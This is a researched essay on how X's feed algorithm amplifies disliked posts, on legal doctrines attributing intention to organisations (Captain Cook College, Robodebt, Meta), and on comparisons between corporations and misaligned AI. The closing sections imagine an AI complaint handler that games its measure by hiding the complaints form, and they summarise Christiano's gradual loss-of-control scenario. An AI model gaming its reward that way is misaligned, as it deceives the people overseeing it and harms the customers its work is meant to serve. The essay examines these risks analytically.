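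People mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with them. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East, attributes this to how people engaged with posts. They mostly liked posts they agreed with, but often replied to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the promoted posts resembled the ones people had replied to. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, and Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

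The gap between the parties could have another cause. The feed was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. If it had promoted the same posts to everyone, without learning from their replies, it would presumably still have suited Republicans better. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that X may just have more right-wing content. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations. X could do so by changing the weight given to replies for a random half of its users.

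Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms misinterpret every kind of engagement as "a kind of desire for more of that kind of content". Somebody who answers an insult may want to defend a friend or win an argument without wanting more insults. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter and found that, compared with chronological order, ranking by engagement amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

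Users can try to steer the feed. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the 2023 formula gave negative feedback a high weight, so people could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they didn't want. The same is true of the 2026 weights. Suppose our user starts pressing "not interested" on insults, and the predicted chance that they will do so rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The insult's score falls from 0.146 to 0.082, below the friend's photo, which scores 0.104 even without the bonus for mutual followers.

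But if the user also keeps answering the insults, and the predicted chance of a reply rises to 6%, the score climbs back to 0.157. To steer the feed, a user needs some understanding of how it works and enough patience to leave a provocation unanswered today for a better feed next week. When a user fails to do this, their replies are poor evidence of what they want the feed to become.

### By-products that nobody planned

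Lerman thinks platforms can do great harm without anyone intending it. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean a systematic mismatch between the behaviour software predicts and the human goals its predictions are supposed to serve. The software works as its designers intended, but problems arise because quick, emotional reactions are easier to observe and predict than considered judgements. Feedback then amplifies small differences, which across millions of people can produce hostility between groups.

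A reaction has little effect on X's ranking unless the network can predict, at least roughly, which posts will produce it. Predictability alone doesn't raise a post's score, since a post that the network is certain a user will ignore gets a low one. Suppose X added a prediction of whether the user will be glad next year to have read each post. If the network couldn't tell which posts those would be, it would give every candidate about the same figure, and the new term would have almost no effect on their order. Quick reactions would still decide the ranking, even if managers sincerely gave next year's gratitude a very large weight.

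The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, is good evidence that feedback alone can produce large differences in popularity. Participants listened to unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but their popularity varied widely between groups with identical settings. A song's quality, measured separately, was a poor guide to its success. The ranking rule did not personalise or learn. If it had aimed to make a particular song a hit, that song should have become one in every group.

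A feed can start causing harm without a motive, but it is harder to say the harm continues without one once staff know about it and could easily fix it. In July 2026, X seems to have roughly passed Leah Libresco Sargeant's test by dropping a bad effect it could do without, after a delay of unknown length.

### Switching the feed on and off

People have long accused X of political bias. Elon Musk, its owner since 2022, has strong political views, so if the feed favours one side, it is natural to suspect that he wants it to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run without the company's help, on 4,965 active users in the United States over an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

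At the time, users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological list of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of these and paid them to stay on it. This amounted to two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and one that switched it off for about half of the other 3,759.

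| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of President Zelensky of Ukraine | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

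All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The 95% confidence interval for the result on Republican issues, which included inflation, immigration and crime, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be quite small. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, they again found a clear conservative shift from switching the algorithm on. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other one, and Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

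Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off had no effect because users kept following the same accounts. Someone who follows a conservative activist they found through the algorithm will still see that activist's posts in a chronological feed. The data on feeds fit this explanation. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

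This is a plausible explanation, but the researchers compared two groups who had already chosen different feeds, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The chronological group was older, for example, and more likely to have gone to college. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still account for some of it.

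The result suggests a new way to interpret a large study that academics carried out with Meta during the 2020 American election. They replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a very different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. That could mean that feed algorithms don't change political opinions, or that the algorithm had already influenced people through the accounts they followed. Facebook and Instagram may also differ from X. To find out, somebody would have to switch the algorithm on for Facebook and Instagram users who had been using chronological feeds.

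### Who tilted the feed?

An experiment on users can show what a feed does to them, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone intended the effect. Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when the experiment began, and he didn't endorse Trump until a year later. An earlier study, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under previous owners, after its introduction in 2016. So Musk can't be the whole explanation for the tilt, although he could have kept or increased it.

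What the algorithm promoted also fits poorly with a simple instruction to help one party. Posts from conservative activists were 31% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from liberal activists were 25% more common. Posts from liberal and conservative news outlets both fell by more than half. Liberal outlets had supplied more of the chronological feed than conservative ones did, so cutting both by similar proportions removed more liberal posts. Overall, conservative posts became about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

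A formula with no political term in it could favor activists over journalists if activists get more reactions. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk no longer needs to tell his programmers to build his worldview into the algorithm, because it has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That would explain a political tilt that nobody ordered, but it wouldn't clear managers who chose or kept the weights because they liked which side gained.

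A better test would compare conservative and liberal posts that the network predicts will get the same reactions. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something other than predicted engagement would have to be the cause, and investigators could look for the person who added it. X's 2026 release makes this test easier to run on the current feed, but investigators can't use it to recover the formula that ranked participants' feeds in 2023.

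The Meta result doesn't settle the question of motive either, because a company could try to change people's opinions and fail, or change them unintentionally. To learn which happened, an investigator would need to know what the managers expected.

### Measuring a feed's alignment

If a formula can cause harm that nobody designed it to cause, changing the formula may help without changing anyone's motives. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative ranking for X. A language model labels each post with the values it expresses, such as caring, achievement or novelty. Users decide how much weight each value gets, and the software sorts posts by the weighted sum of their labels.

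In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, the researchers showed people their own X feed in the original order and the new one, without saying which was which. Participants could tell them apart, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. This is evidence that the weights had a recognisable effect, but it doesn't show that people would be happier with the new feed after a month.

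Across 188 feeds, the researchers compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of posts, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.06. If there are no ties, the rankings put about 53% of pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. X's ranking was almost unrelated to what people valued, rather than the reverse of it.

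The new feed has the same basic design as X's, a sum of weighted numbers. The software doesn't start to care about anybody when a user turns up the weight on caring, so a feed can evidently become better aligned with someone's values without acquiring values of its own.

The meaning of "better aligned" is less clear. A Netflix engineer has objected that nobody has said how to measure a recommender's alignment. Netflix's history suggests that this is a real difficulty. The company originally recommended films that a user would probably rate highly, and in 2006 it offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of those ratings. According to Narayanan, it has since moved to a more complex approach.

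Researchers now have measures, but these capture different things. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared two orderings of the same posts, Epstein and colleagues compared the values in promoted posts with answers to a questionnaire, and Milli and colleagues asked people how posts made them feel. A feed could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, someone who values tradition might get a feed full of posts that celebrate it and become increasingly hostile to people who disagree. Epstein told 404 Media that he finds the prospect of such "value echo chambers" frightening.

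The engineer's objection therefore works well against the general claim that a feed is aligned or misaligned, but it is weaker against a specific claim, such as that X's feed promoted posts that clashed with the values its users reported in 2024. Anyone with access to the feeds and the questionnaires can check that claim.

Users' values may change while researchers measure them. If seven weeks of a feed can change which political issues people consider important, a feed could come to match its users' values partly by changing those values. A better match over time might then be a sign of influence instead of better service. To tell the difference, researchers need to record what people valued before they saw the feed and follow a comparison group who never used it.

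## How courts decide what an organisation intended

An outside researcher can rarely find out what a company's managers expected, but a court can order the company to hand over its documents. Courts often have to decide what the company itself knew or meant to do, because a false statement is a more serious wrong if the speaker knew it was false, and judges punish deliberate harm more severely than accidents. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant notes that states of mind affect how regulators enforce laws and what penalties courts impose, even when those laws don't require proof of them.

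Lawyers use the term **attribution** for the rules that determine whose acts and states of mind count as an organisation's own. A court can apply these rules without deciding whether a company is a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Judges have tried three main methods: finding a senior person who is guilty, adding up what different employees knew, and looking at how the organisation works.

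### A guilty person near the top

English courts have traditionally looked for somebody senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". If that person had a guilty state of mind, the courts attributed it to the company. Few people qualify under this identification doctrine. Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience*, lists the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior officers or delegates.

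The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheap packets and charged a customer the full price. Tesco blamed the shop's manager, who should have noticed, and escaped conviction because the House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was too junior to count as the company. In a 2018 case against Barclays, the High Court decided that even the chief executive didn't count as the bank for the deal at issue, because the board had kept the final say over it.

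The doctrine therefore works well for a small firm whose owner decides everything, and badly for a large one. The legal scholar James Gobert, whom Bant quotes, observed that it "works best in cases where it is needed least". The doctrine also gives senior people a reason not to find out what their firm is doing. At an Australian inquiry into banking, one executive after another testified that they had not personally known their firms were charging customers for services the firms never provided.

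Parliament loosened the rule for economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. An organisation is now guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. A chief executive would clearly count, but the manager of one Tesco shop probably still wouldn't. Prosecutors must still find one person who committed the whole crime. In its Crime and Policing Bill, the government later proposed extending the new rule to all crimes.

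### Adding up what employees knew

An American court tried another approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

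The crime also had to be wilful. The court held that the jury could infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties, rather than by adding together what individual employees knew.

A court that adds up what different employees know can reach the odd conclusion that a company knew of a danger that had not occurred to anyone. Suppose an engineer at the heater company knows that one model overheats after ten hours, and a sales manager knows that hotels leave it on all night. Together they know enough to work out that hotel guests are in danger, but neither has done so. It seems fairer to ask whether the company should have had some way for the engineer to warn the sales manager, but a company that lacks one may only be careless.

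In *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016), James Edelman, then a judge of Australia's Federal Court, would not combine what two bankers separately knew into a finding that the bank had acted unconscionably. Bant adds the practical objection that when software does most of an organisation's work, there may be hardly any human knowledge to combine.

### Reading intention from a system

Bant proposes a third method, which she calls systems intentionality. On this view, a company's states of mind are in the systems, policies and practices it uses, so a court can identify those states of mind without finding a guilty employee.

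She illustrates it with a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe evidently means to bake a cake and must know roughly what to do with flour and eggs, even if a food processor does the mixing. If the result is pancakes, the cook may have made a mistake. But a cook who keeps making pancakes and starts selling them is using a pancake recipe, even if it is labelled a cake recipe.

The argument for companies is that a system exists to produce coordinated conduct, so a company that runs one intends that conduct. The company also knows the main features the system needs in order to work. Intending the results is a separate matter, but Bant thinks a court may find that a company intends a result when its system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, would require the company to prove any claim of accident or mistake, because a complicated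 system seldom runs smoothly by chance.

Some Australian financial firms took life insurance premiums from customers who had died, and blamed their computers. Bant replies that a firm selling life insurance knows its customers will die. The firms had set their software to keep charging until somebody intervened, with no working check for when to stop. She treats the missing check as part of the system's design, particularly when a firm carried on for years despite complaints. She accepts that real errors happen. In a 2022 case against the financial firm AMP, the judge accepted that a coding error had caused improper fees, though he noted that the company had failed to detect it.

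Bant's view resembles Stafford Beer's slogan about the purpose of a system, but it gives more weight to how an organisation responds to its results, so it doesn't imply that a cancer hospital intends its failures. She also judges intent by what staff do in practice, so a company can't rely on a written policy that everyone ignores.

### Captain Cook College

The High Court of Australia considered this kind of reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Productivity Partners, trading as Captain Cook College, sold online diploma courses. Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid a student's fees to the college, and the student owed the government 120% of that amount. The debt arose if the student was still enrolled on a "census date" two weeks into a unit, even if they had never logged in.

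*Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), which reproduces long extracts from the judgments, describes how the college recruited students through agents, who earned commission on students who passed the census date. Managers knew that agents might lie to applicants, offer them free laptops or fill in their forms, and the college's complaints register recorded many cases of misconduct.

The college had two safeguards. Before enrolling applicants, staff phoned them without the agent present to check that they were genuine, understood the debt and were suited to the course. If a student didn't attend online in the first week and couldn't be reached after at least nine attempts, staff withdrew them before the debt arose.

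In July 2015 the college made only 14% of its budgeted profit, and by August agents who disliked its enrolment process were taking students to other colleges. On 7 September it abolished both safeguards and did not replace the withdrawal process. Applicants now took part in a call to the college that consisted mostly of yes-or-no questions and scripted information, usually with the agent beside them.

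| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Students who withdrew before the census date | About 50% (January to August 2015) | 24% (October 2015) |
| Students past the census date who completed no unit | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Monthly income from the loan scheme | A$326,125 (August 2015) | About A$18.9 million (December 2015) |

Combining the first two rows shows roughly what this meant for students. Of every 100 people who enrolled under the old process, about 41 ended up with a debt and no completed unit, compared with about 75 under the new one. The number who completed anything fell from about nine in every 100 to about one.

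The college stopped enrolling students in December 2015, after the government capped the loans, but kept claiming money for existing students until September 2016. The ACCC, the Australian consumer regulator that brought the case, says in *High Court dismisses Captain Cook College's appeal against systemic unconscionable conduct finding* that the college claimed more than A$50 million in all, and that about 86% of the students never logged in.

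Even with the safeguards, four out of five students who passed the census date had completed nothing, so the old process had not worked well. The case depended on the change and the reasons for it. The trial judge said it would have been "quite different" if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how. The college's decision, like a change to a feed's ranking formula, was better evidence of its priorities than an ordinary month's results could be.

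### How two judges found an intention

Australian consumer law forbids businesses to act unconscionably, and this covers a "system of conduct" even if no particular victim can be named. The college argued that it hadn't intended the risks to come about, since it still investigated complaints against agents. The High Court dismissed its appeal.

Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that systems are "inherently purposive", because they connect steps to an end. Evidence of a company's system can come from inside the company, such as its scripts, pay and promotion criteria, complaint procedures and default software settings, or from outside, in patterns of harm to a type of customer. In the case before her, a college had removed controls that it knew protected students, to increase its profit. She inferred the college's intention from the design of the new system.

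James Edelman, by then a High Court judge, took a slightly different approach, treating a corporation as a construct and talk of its intentions as legal shorthand. Usually the shorthand refers to a person whose intention counts as the company's. But he thought a court could also attribute an intention to the company directly from its system, even if no individual had held it. One reason was that people in groups may defer to a policy or to one another without wanting the result themselves.

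Edelman defined intention as choosing something, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A person who flies from London to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. He concluded that the college had chosen an increase in misconduct and in unsuitable students as a means to higher profits, though he accepted that it didn't want either for its own sake.

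This reasoning is strongest for the students whom nobody could reach. The withdrawal process had removed exactly those students, so abolishing it could make the college more money only if unresponsive people stayed enrolled. The reasoning is weaker for the agents' misconduct. The college wanted more applicants, and honest recruitment would presumably have served that aim just as well. Edelman says that foreseeing a consequence, even an inevitable one, is only evidence of intending it. To call the misconduct a chosen means, he has to infer that the college was counting on it.

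### What the case leaves open

The seven judges didn't all reason in the same way. The law professor Neil Foster notes that two wrote jointly and the other five separately, in an email discussion published as *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (Bant 2024). Bant reads two of the others, Justices Steward and Beech-Jones, as agreeing with Gordon on the relevant points. If she is right, a majority of four accepted some form of systems reasoning. She thinks Gordon and Edelman stated it broadly enough to apply elsewhere in civil and criminal law. But the statute in this case explicitly refers to systems, and later courts may limit the reasoning to similar statutes.

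The judges also left some doubt about when a system belongs to a company. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant objects that this could bring back the search for a guilty executive, and would let managers plead ignorance of a bad practice that the company's training and bonuses had encouraged for years. Gordon said that a system can develop organically as a practice. This would cover a sales team's habit of teaching each new recruit the same lie, even if no director approved it.

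The case was also a fairly easy test, because plenty of individuals knew about the conduct. Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, chaired the meeting at which managers came to expect that the changes would go ahead, and he followed their effects closely. The college's chief executive admitted his part shortly before the trial. Wills argued that he hadn't known the conduct was unconscionable, but the court held that he needed to know only the essential facts, not how a judge would describe them. According to the High Court of Australia's official summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the parent company was liable too, because Wills's knowledge and conduct counted as its own. Its liability therefore rested on attribution through an individual, the method that the systems approach is meant to supplement.

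### Robodebt

Bant has also applied her model to a government. In mid-2016 Australia introduced an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, but the scheme used their annual income divided by 26.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software records A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight in which she claimed, and sends her a bill.

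Officials had previously used averaging mainly to decide which cases to investigate. Robodebt removed most of the human checking and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with pay records from many years before. The government also abolished a six-year limit on claims and could take the money without going to court. When people challenged their debts at a tribunal, the government defended the cases but never appealed when it lost. Only appeal decisions were published, so the public didn't see these losses. The scheme ended in May 2020.

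Ministers said that officials hadn't told them about the problems, and senior officials said they hadn't understood the scheme. The judge in a class action thought they should have known that averaging was unreliable, but said that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". A royal commission later found enough evidence against some individuals to recommend civil action or prosecution.

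Bant asks instead what the Commonwealth of Australia, as a legal person, knew. It knew that the scheme averaged incomes and that many people on benefits have unstable incomes, so it knew the scheme would produce false debts. She concludes that it was seriously reckless, meaning that it unreasonably went ahead despite a known risk. She also argues that its main purpose was to raise revenue and that it arguably set out to exploit vulnerable people, since the scheme could bring in large sums only if many of them could not fight back.

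The charge of recklessness is convincing, especially because the government kept averaging even though each tribunal defeat gave it a reason to stop. The claim about purpose is more doubtful. The government might have removed the checks to save on staff, or because it believed that most of the debts were real. Greed could explain four years of false debts, but so could officials' fear of telling a minister that the savings he had promised were not real. Bant presents her analysis as a thought experiment, and no court has adopted it.

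### Is English law moving the same way?

The legal scholar Ben Chester Cheong argued in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* (2026) that English courts have already begun to reason about systems without saying so. His main examples are three cases in which people harmed by a subsidiary sued its parent company: *Chandler*, over asbestos in a British factory; *Vedanta*, over pollution from a Zambian copper mine; and *Okpabi*, over oil spills in Nigeria. The judges looked at how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the subsidiary's handling of the risk.

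In these cases, courts treated a company's procedures as evidence of its responsibility, but the claims were for negligence, so the claimants didn't have to prove that anybody intended harm. A court could also accept that group-wide safety rules give a parent company a duty of care, yet still require a guilty individual before finding a company liable for fraud. The court in *Productivity Partners* went further by using procedures to establish intention. Parliament may be more likely than the English courts to adopt that approach. Bant reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on changes to the law, thought her model worth trying in legislation.

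### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her mental health when she was a child. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, so this finding alone doesn't show what either company wanted. But the jury also found "malice, oppression or fraud", which allows punitive damages in California. The total award was $6 million.

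The legal definition of malice includes despicable conduct by somebody who consciously disregards other people's safety, as well as conduct meant to cause harm. The jury could therefore have found malice without deciding that either company meant to hurt children. Californian law also requires that an officer, director or "managing agent" of the company took part in the malice, oppression or fraud, or authorised or ratified it. This requirement is closer to the identification doctrine than to Bant's model.

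That helps to explain why internal documents were the main evidence. A document can show that a senior manager read a warning about teenagers and did nothing, which a ranking formula can't show even if it reveals that the company rewarded the time people spend on an app. But large companies produce enormous numbers of documents, and lawyers choose the worst ones. A worried email from a researcher is evidence that somebody raised a concern, but it takes further evidence to show who saw it and what they decided.

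The companies deny liability. They blamed the woman's difficulties on other events in her life, not their platforms, and Google says that YouTube, which it owns, is a streaming service rather than social media. After the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, the companies appealed. An appeal court could change the outcome without settling what the companies intended, for example by ruling that the law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts covers some of the features at issue.

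The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state, which accused it of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta said it would appeal. New Mexico's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on how many violations a jury counts. The much larger sum therefore doesn't mean the jury found a worse motive. The case was also about what Meta told people, and a company can wilfully mislead the public about a harm it never wanted to cause.

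### When carelessness looks like intention

Bant's systems approach is most useful where no individual planned the harm, as with the feed that ended up provoking quarrels because a team kept whichever changes brought people back to the app. A court applying the identification doctrine would find no guilty executive, and adding up what employees know wouldn't help if none of them had noticed the quarrels. Under the systems approach, the court could still examine what the company tested for, what it didn't measure and what it did when users complained.

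But the approach could also find an intention too early. In one sense, the team's tests selected quarrels as a means to more visits, which resembles Edelman's definition of intention. It would be strange, though, to say that the company had chosen the quarrels before anyone had noticed them. The company was careless, because it chose a method of testing without checking for side effects. The case for intention becomes stronger once staff report the quarrels and managers keep the changes anyway.

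Missing safeguards raise a similar difficulty. Captain Cook College and the Australian government both removed existing checks, so somebody must have considered doing without them. A new company that never thought of a check hasn't made a choice in the same sense. Bant would let the company show that it made a mistake, but evidence of not having thought of something is hard to produce. Putting that burden on the defendant is also more troubling in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove guilt.

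A court could reduce these problems by distinguishing recklessness from intention, and by asking when the company learned of the harm and whether it had a workable alternative. Bant's model allows a court to do both. The danger is that a judge who knows how a system turned out will think its design made the result obvious.

### Harm without a defendant

Systems reasoning also requires the system to belong to an organisation, though the system can extend beyond a single company. Bant argues that a parent company can act through a network of subsidiaries, contractors and software if it has adopted the way they work together. Captain Cook College recruited students partly through outside marketing agencies, but the college set the commission and decided which checks the agents had to get past.

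The market for diplomas had no such owner. Recruitment agents could take their students to whichever college enrolled them most easily, so colleges with strict checks lost business to colleges with lax ones. Captain Cook College dropped its safeguards partly for this reason. Its rivals could loosen their checks without agreeing on a plan, and each could say it was only keeping up with the others.

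The trial judge rejected that excuse. He said a college's conduct doesn't become acceptable because everyone is "rorting" (dishonestly exploiting) a badly designed scheme. The ACCC has also won judgments against several other colleges, including record penalties of A$438 million against one college and its marketing arm. But it had to sue each college separately, and no court could order the market to stop rewarding lax enrolment. The government removed that reward by capping the loans and then replacing the scheme from January 2017.

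## Corporations as slow artificial intelligences, and what changes when AI does their work

Captain Cook College became good at producing the enrolments that the government paid for, but it taught most of its students nothing. AI researchers worry that software will fail in a similar way, by increasing the number its designers chose at the expense of what that number was meant to measure. Several writers go further and argue that corporations already are the dangerous AI that people fear.

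### "Very old, very slow AIs"

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers saw very little risk of robots taking over the world. He was more concerned about corporations, which fit a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent. Most of a corporation's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its staff, but Kuipers took Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 to show that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member. He also thought competition gives corporations a drive to survive, because those that fail to protect their wealth disappear. If things went badly, he expected people to end up like chickens and dairy cows, subjugated but not extinct.

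*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), begins with Elon Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never consider whether this was a good idea, until he realised that corporations behave the same way. Their managers can presumably have second thoughts, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

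In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk given the same month, the novelist Charles Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". All companies share the goal of bringing in revenue, whatever they make, because they go bust without it. Stross compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. Presumably no car maker wants road accidents to kill about 1.25 million people a year, but the car, oil and road-building industries together keep selling more cars.

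Some people argue that corporations show what misaligned AI would be like. On this view, people build corporations to serve human purposes, but a corporation survives by increasing a narrow measure, usually revenue or profit, and keeps doing so even when that no longer serves those purposes. By then its makers may be unable to correct it, because it has the money to influence voters and regulators. Researchers fear that people will build AI systems that pursue a narrow measure and resist correction in much the same way.

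Real corporations are less single-minded than this. Kuipers notes that American law lets directors consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders. The drive to survive also has limits. In a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, a Delaware court held that once a company's sale is inevitable, the board must get shareholders the highest price, whatever that means for the company's future. People have sometimes corrected whole industries, too. Stross points out that cars in the 1950s didn't have seat belts as standard, and that regulation has made cars much safer since.

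### What the likeness can and cannot show

Chiang thought the fear of superintelligent AI was sincere but did not reflect a real threat. In his view, technologists had imagined a machine that behaved like their own companies. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that two things being alike doesn't show that one of them will never exist. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, for example, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one.

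Alexander accepted the comparison between companies and AI. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. A superintelligent AI could similarly understand what people value without caring about it. Some of Alexander's readers complained that he had mistaken Chiang's essay about capitalism for one about AI. Most of the essay is about companies, but Chiang also dismissed a claim about AI, and Alexander's objection to that dismissal seems right.

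### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, thinks the likeness between corporations and such an AI is weak. In his reply, *Corporations vs. superintelligences* on Arbital, he goes through the abilities that would make an AI dangerous and considers which of them corporations have.

Corporations far outperform individuals at work they can divide up. No single Boeing engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But in 2010, Microsoft's thousands of employees together could have played Go little better than the strongest player among them, who would have lost to the world champion.

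Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so people can often see a better way for a corporation to reach its goals than the one it is following. This would not be true of an AI far better than people at strategy, because it would already have considered any improvement they could suggest.

This is a good reason to expect superintelligent AI to be harder to control than a company, since an overseer who can out-think a company may be able to predict what it will try next. But seeing a better strategy doesn't give anyone the power to stop the current one. An engineer at the heater company may see that hiding a fault will cost more than a recall and still have no say in the decision. Tobacco companies did enormous harm for decades with strategies that many outsiders understood.

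Yudkowsky also points out that even a tobacco company is made up entirely of people, who might object to being turned into paperclips. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, much of the benefit would go to people who took none of the legal risk.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measure superintelligence against large organisations. They suggest that it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and take at most a tenth of the time. By that standard no corporation is superintelligent, however much harm it does.

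### Speed, copies and people who talk

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that software has over people and that grow as computers improve. The following comparison draws on that list and on Yudkowsky's points about staff.

| | Company run by people | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hiring more people doesn't make anyone think faster | Better hardware can make the same system think faster |
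| Copying | New staff need training, and some knowledge leaves with the old staff | Engineers can copy a system along with everything it has learned |
| Self-modification | Managers can change rules and replace people, but can't redesign anyone's brain | A system that is good at AI research could help to redesign itself |
| Refusing and leaking | Plans need people, who may refuse or call a journalist | Identical copies may all comply or all refuse |

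An invented example shows how much the last row could matter. Suppose 300 people at the heater company know that it is hiding a dangerous fault, and each has a 1% chance of telling the safety inspector. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will tell is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

If AI does most of the work and only five people know about the fault, the chance that it gets reported falls to about 5%. Replacing the other 295 people with copies of one AI model that has a 1% chance of reporting the fault raises that to only about 6% if all the copies make the same decision.

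Real employees don't decide independently, because fear and loyalty spread through an office. Many officials knew that Robodebt averaged people's incomes, and the scheme still ran for years. Copies of a model could even be a better safeguard than people. If a developer successfully trained the model to report dangerous faults, all 295 copies would report them. But a company that managed to train this habit out of the model would remove it from every copy at once, which no company can do with its staff.

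### When the measure takes over

In his talk, Stross said that a company keeps each person only as long as they do their job more efficiently than software would. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) reports that organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent achievements includes AI's translation of Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A programmer who translated 200 lines every working day would need about ten years. However, this job was unusually well defined because the old program showed what the new one had to do, and much of a manager's work has no such standard.

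In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, and progress on other goals to lag. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to measure success.

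Suppose the heater company puts AI in charge of complaints and rewards it for reducing their number. The AI could pass reports of faults to the engineers, or it could make the complaints form hard to find, which is cheaper. A manager notices and switches to a customer survey, and the AI learns what raises survey scores. Christiano thinks people will be able to fix their measures like this for a while. He expects that as the economy becomes harder to understand, they will need AI to make these fixes too, and will have to judge that AI by something they can measure.

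He doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He thinks people will actually get richer for a time, and the loss of control will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down may fall behind economically and militarily.

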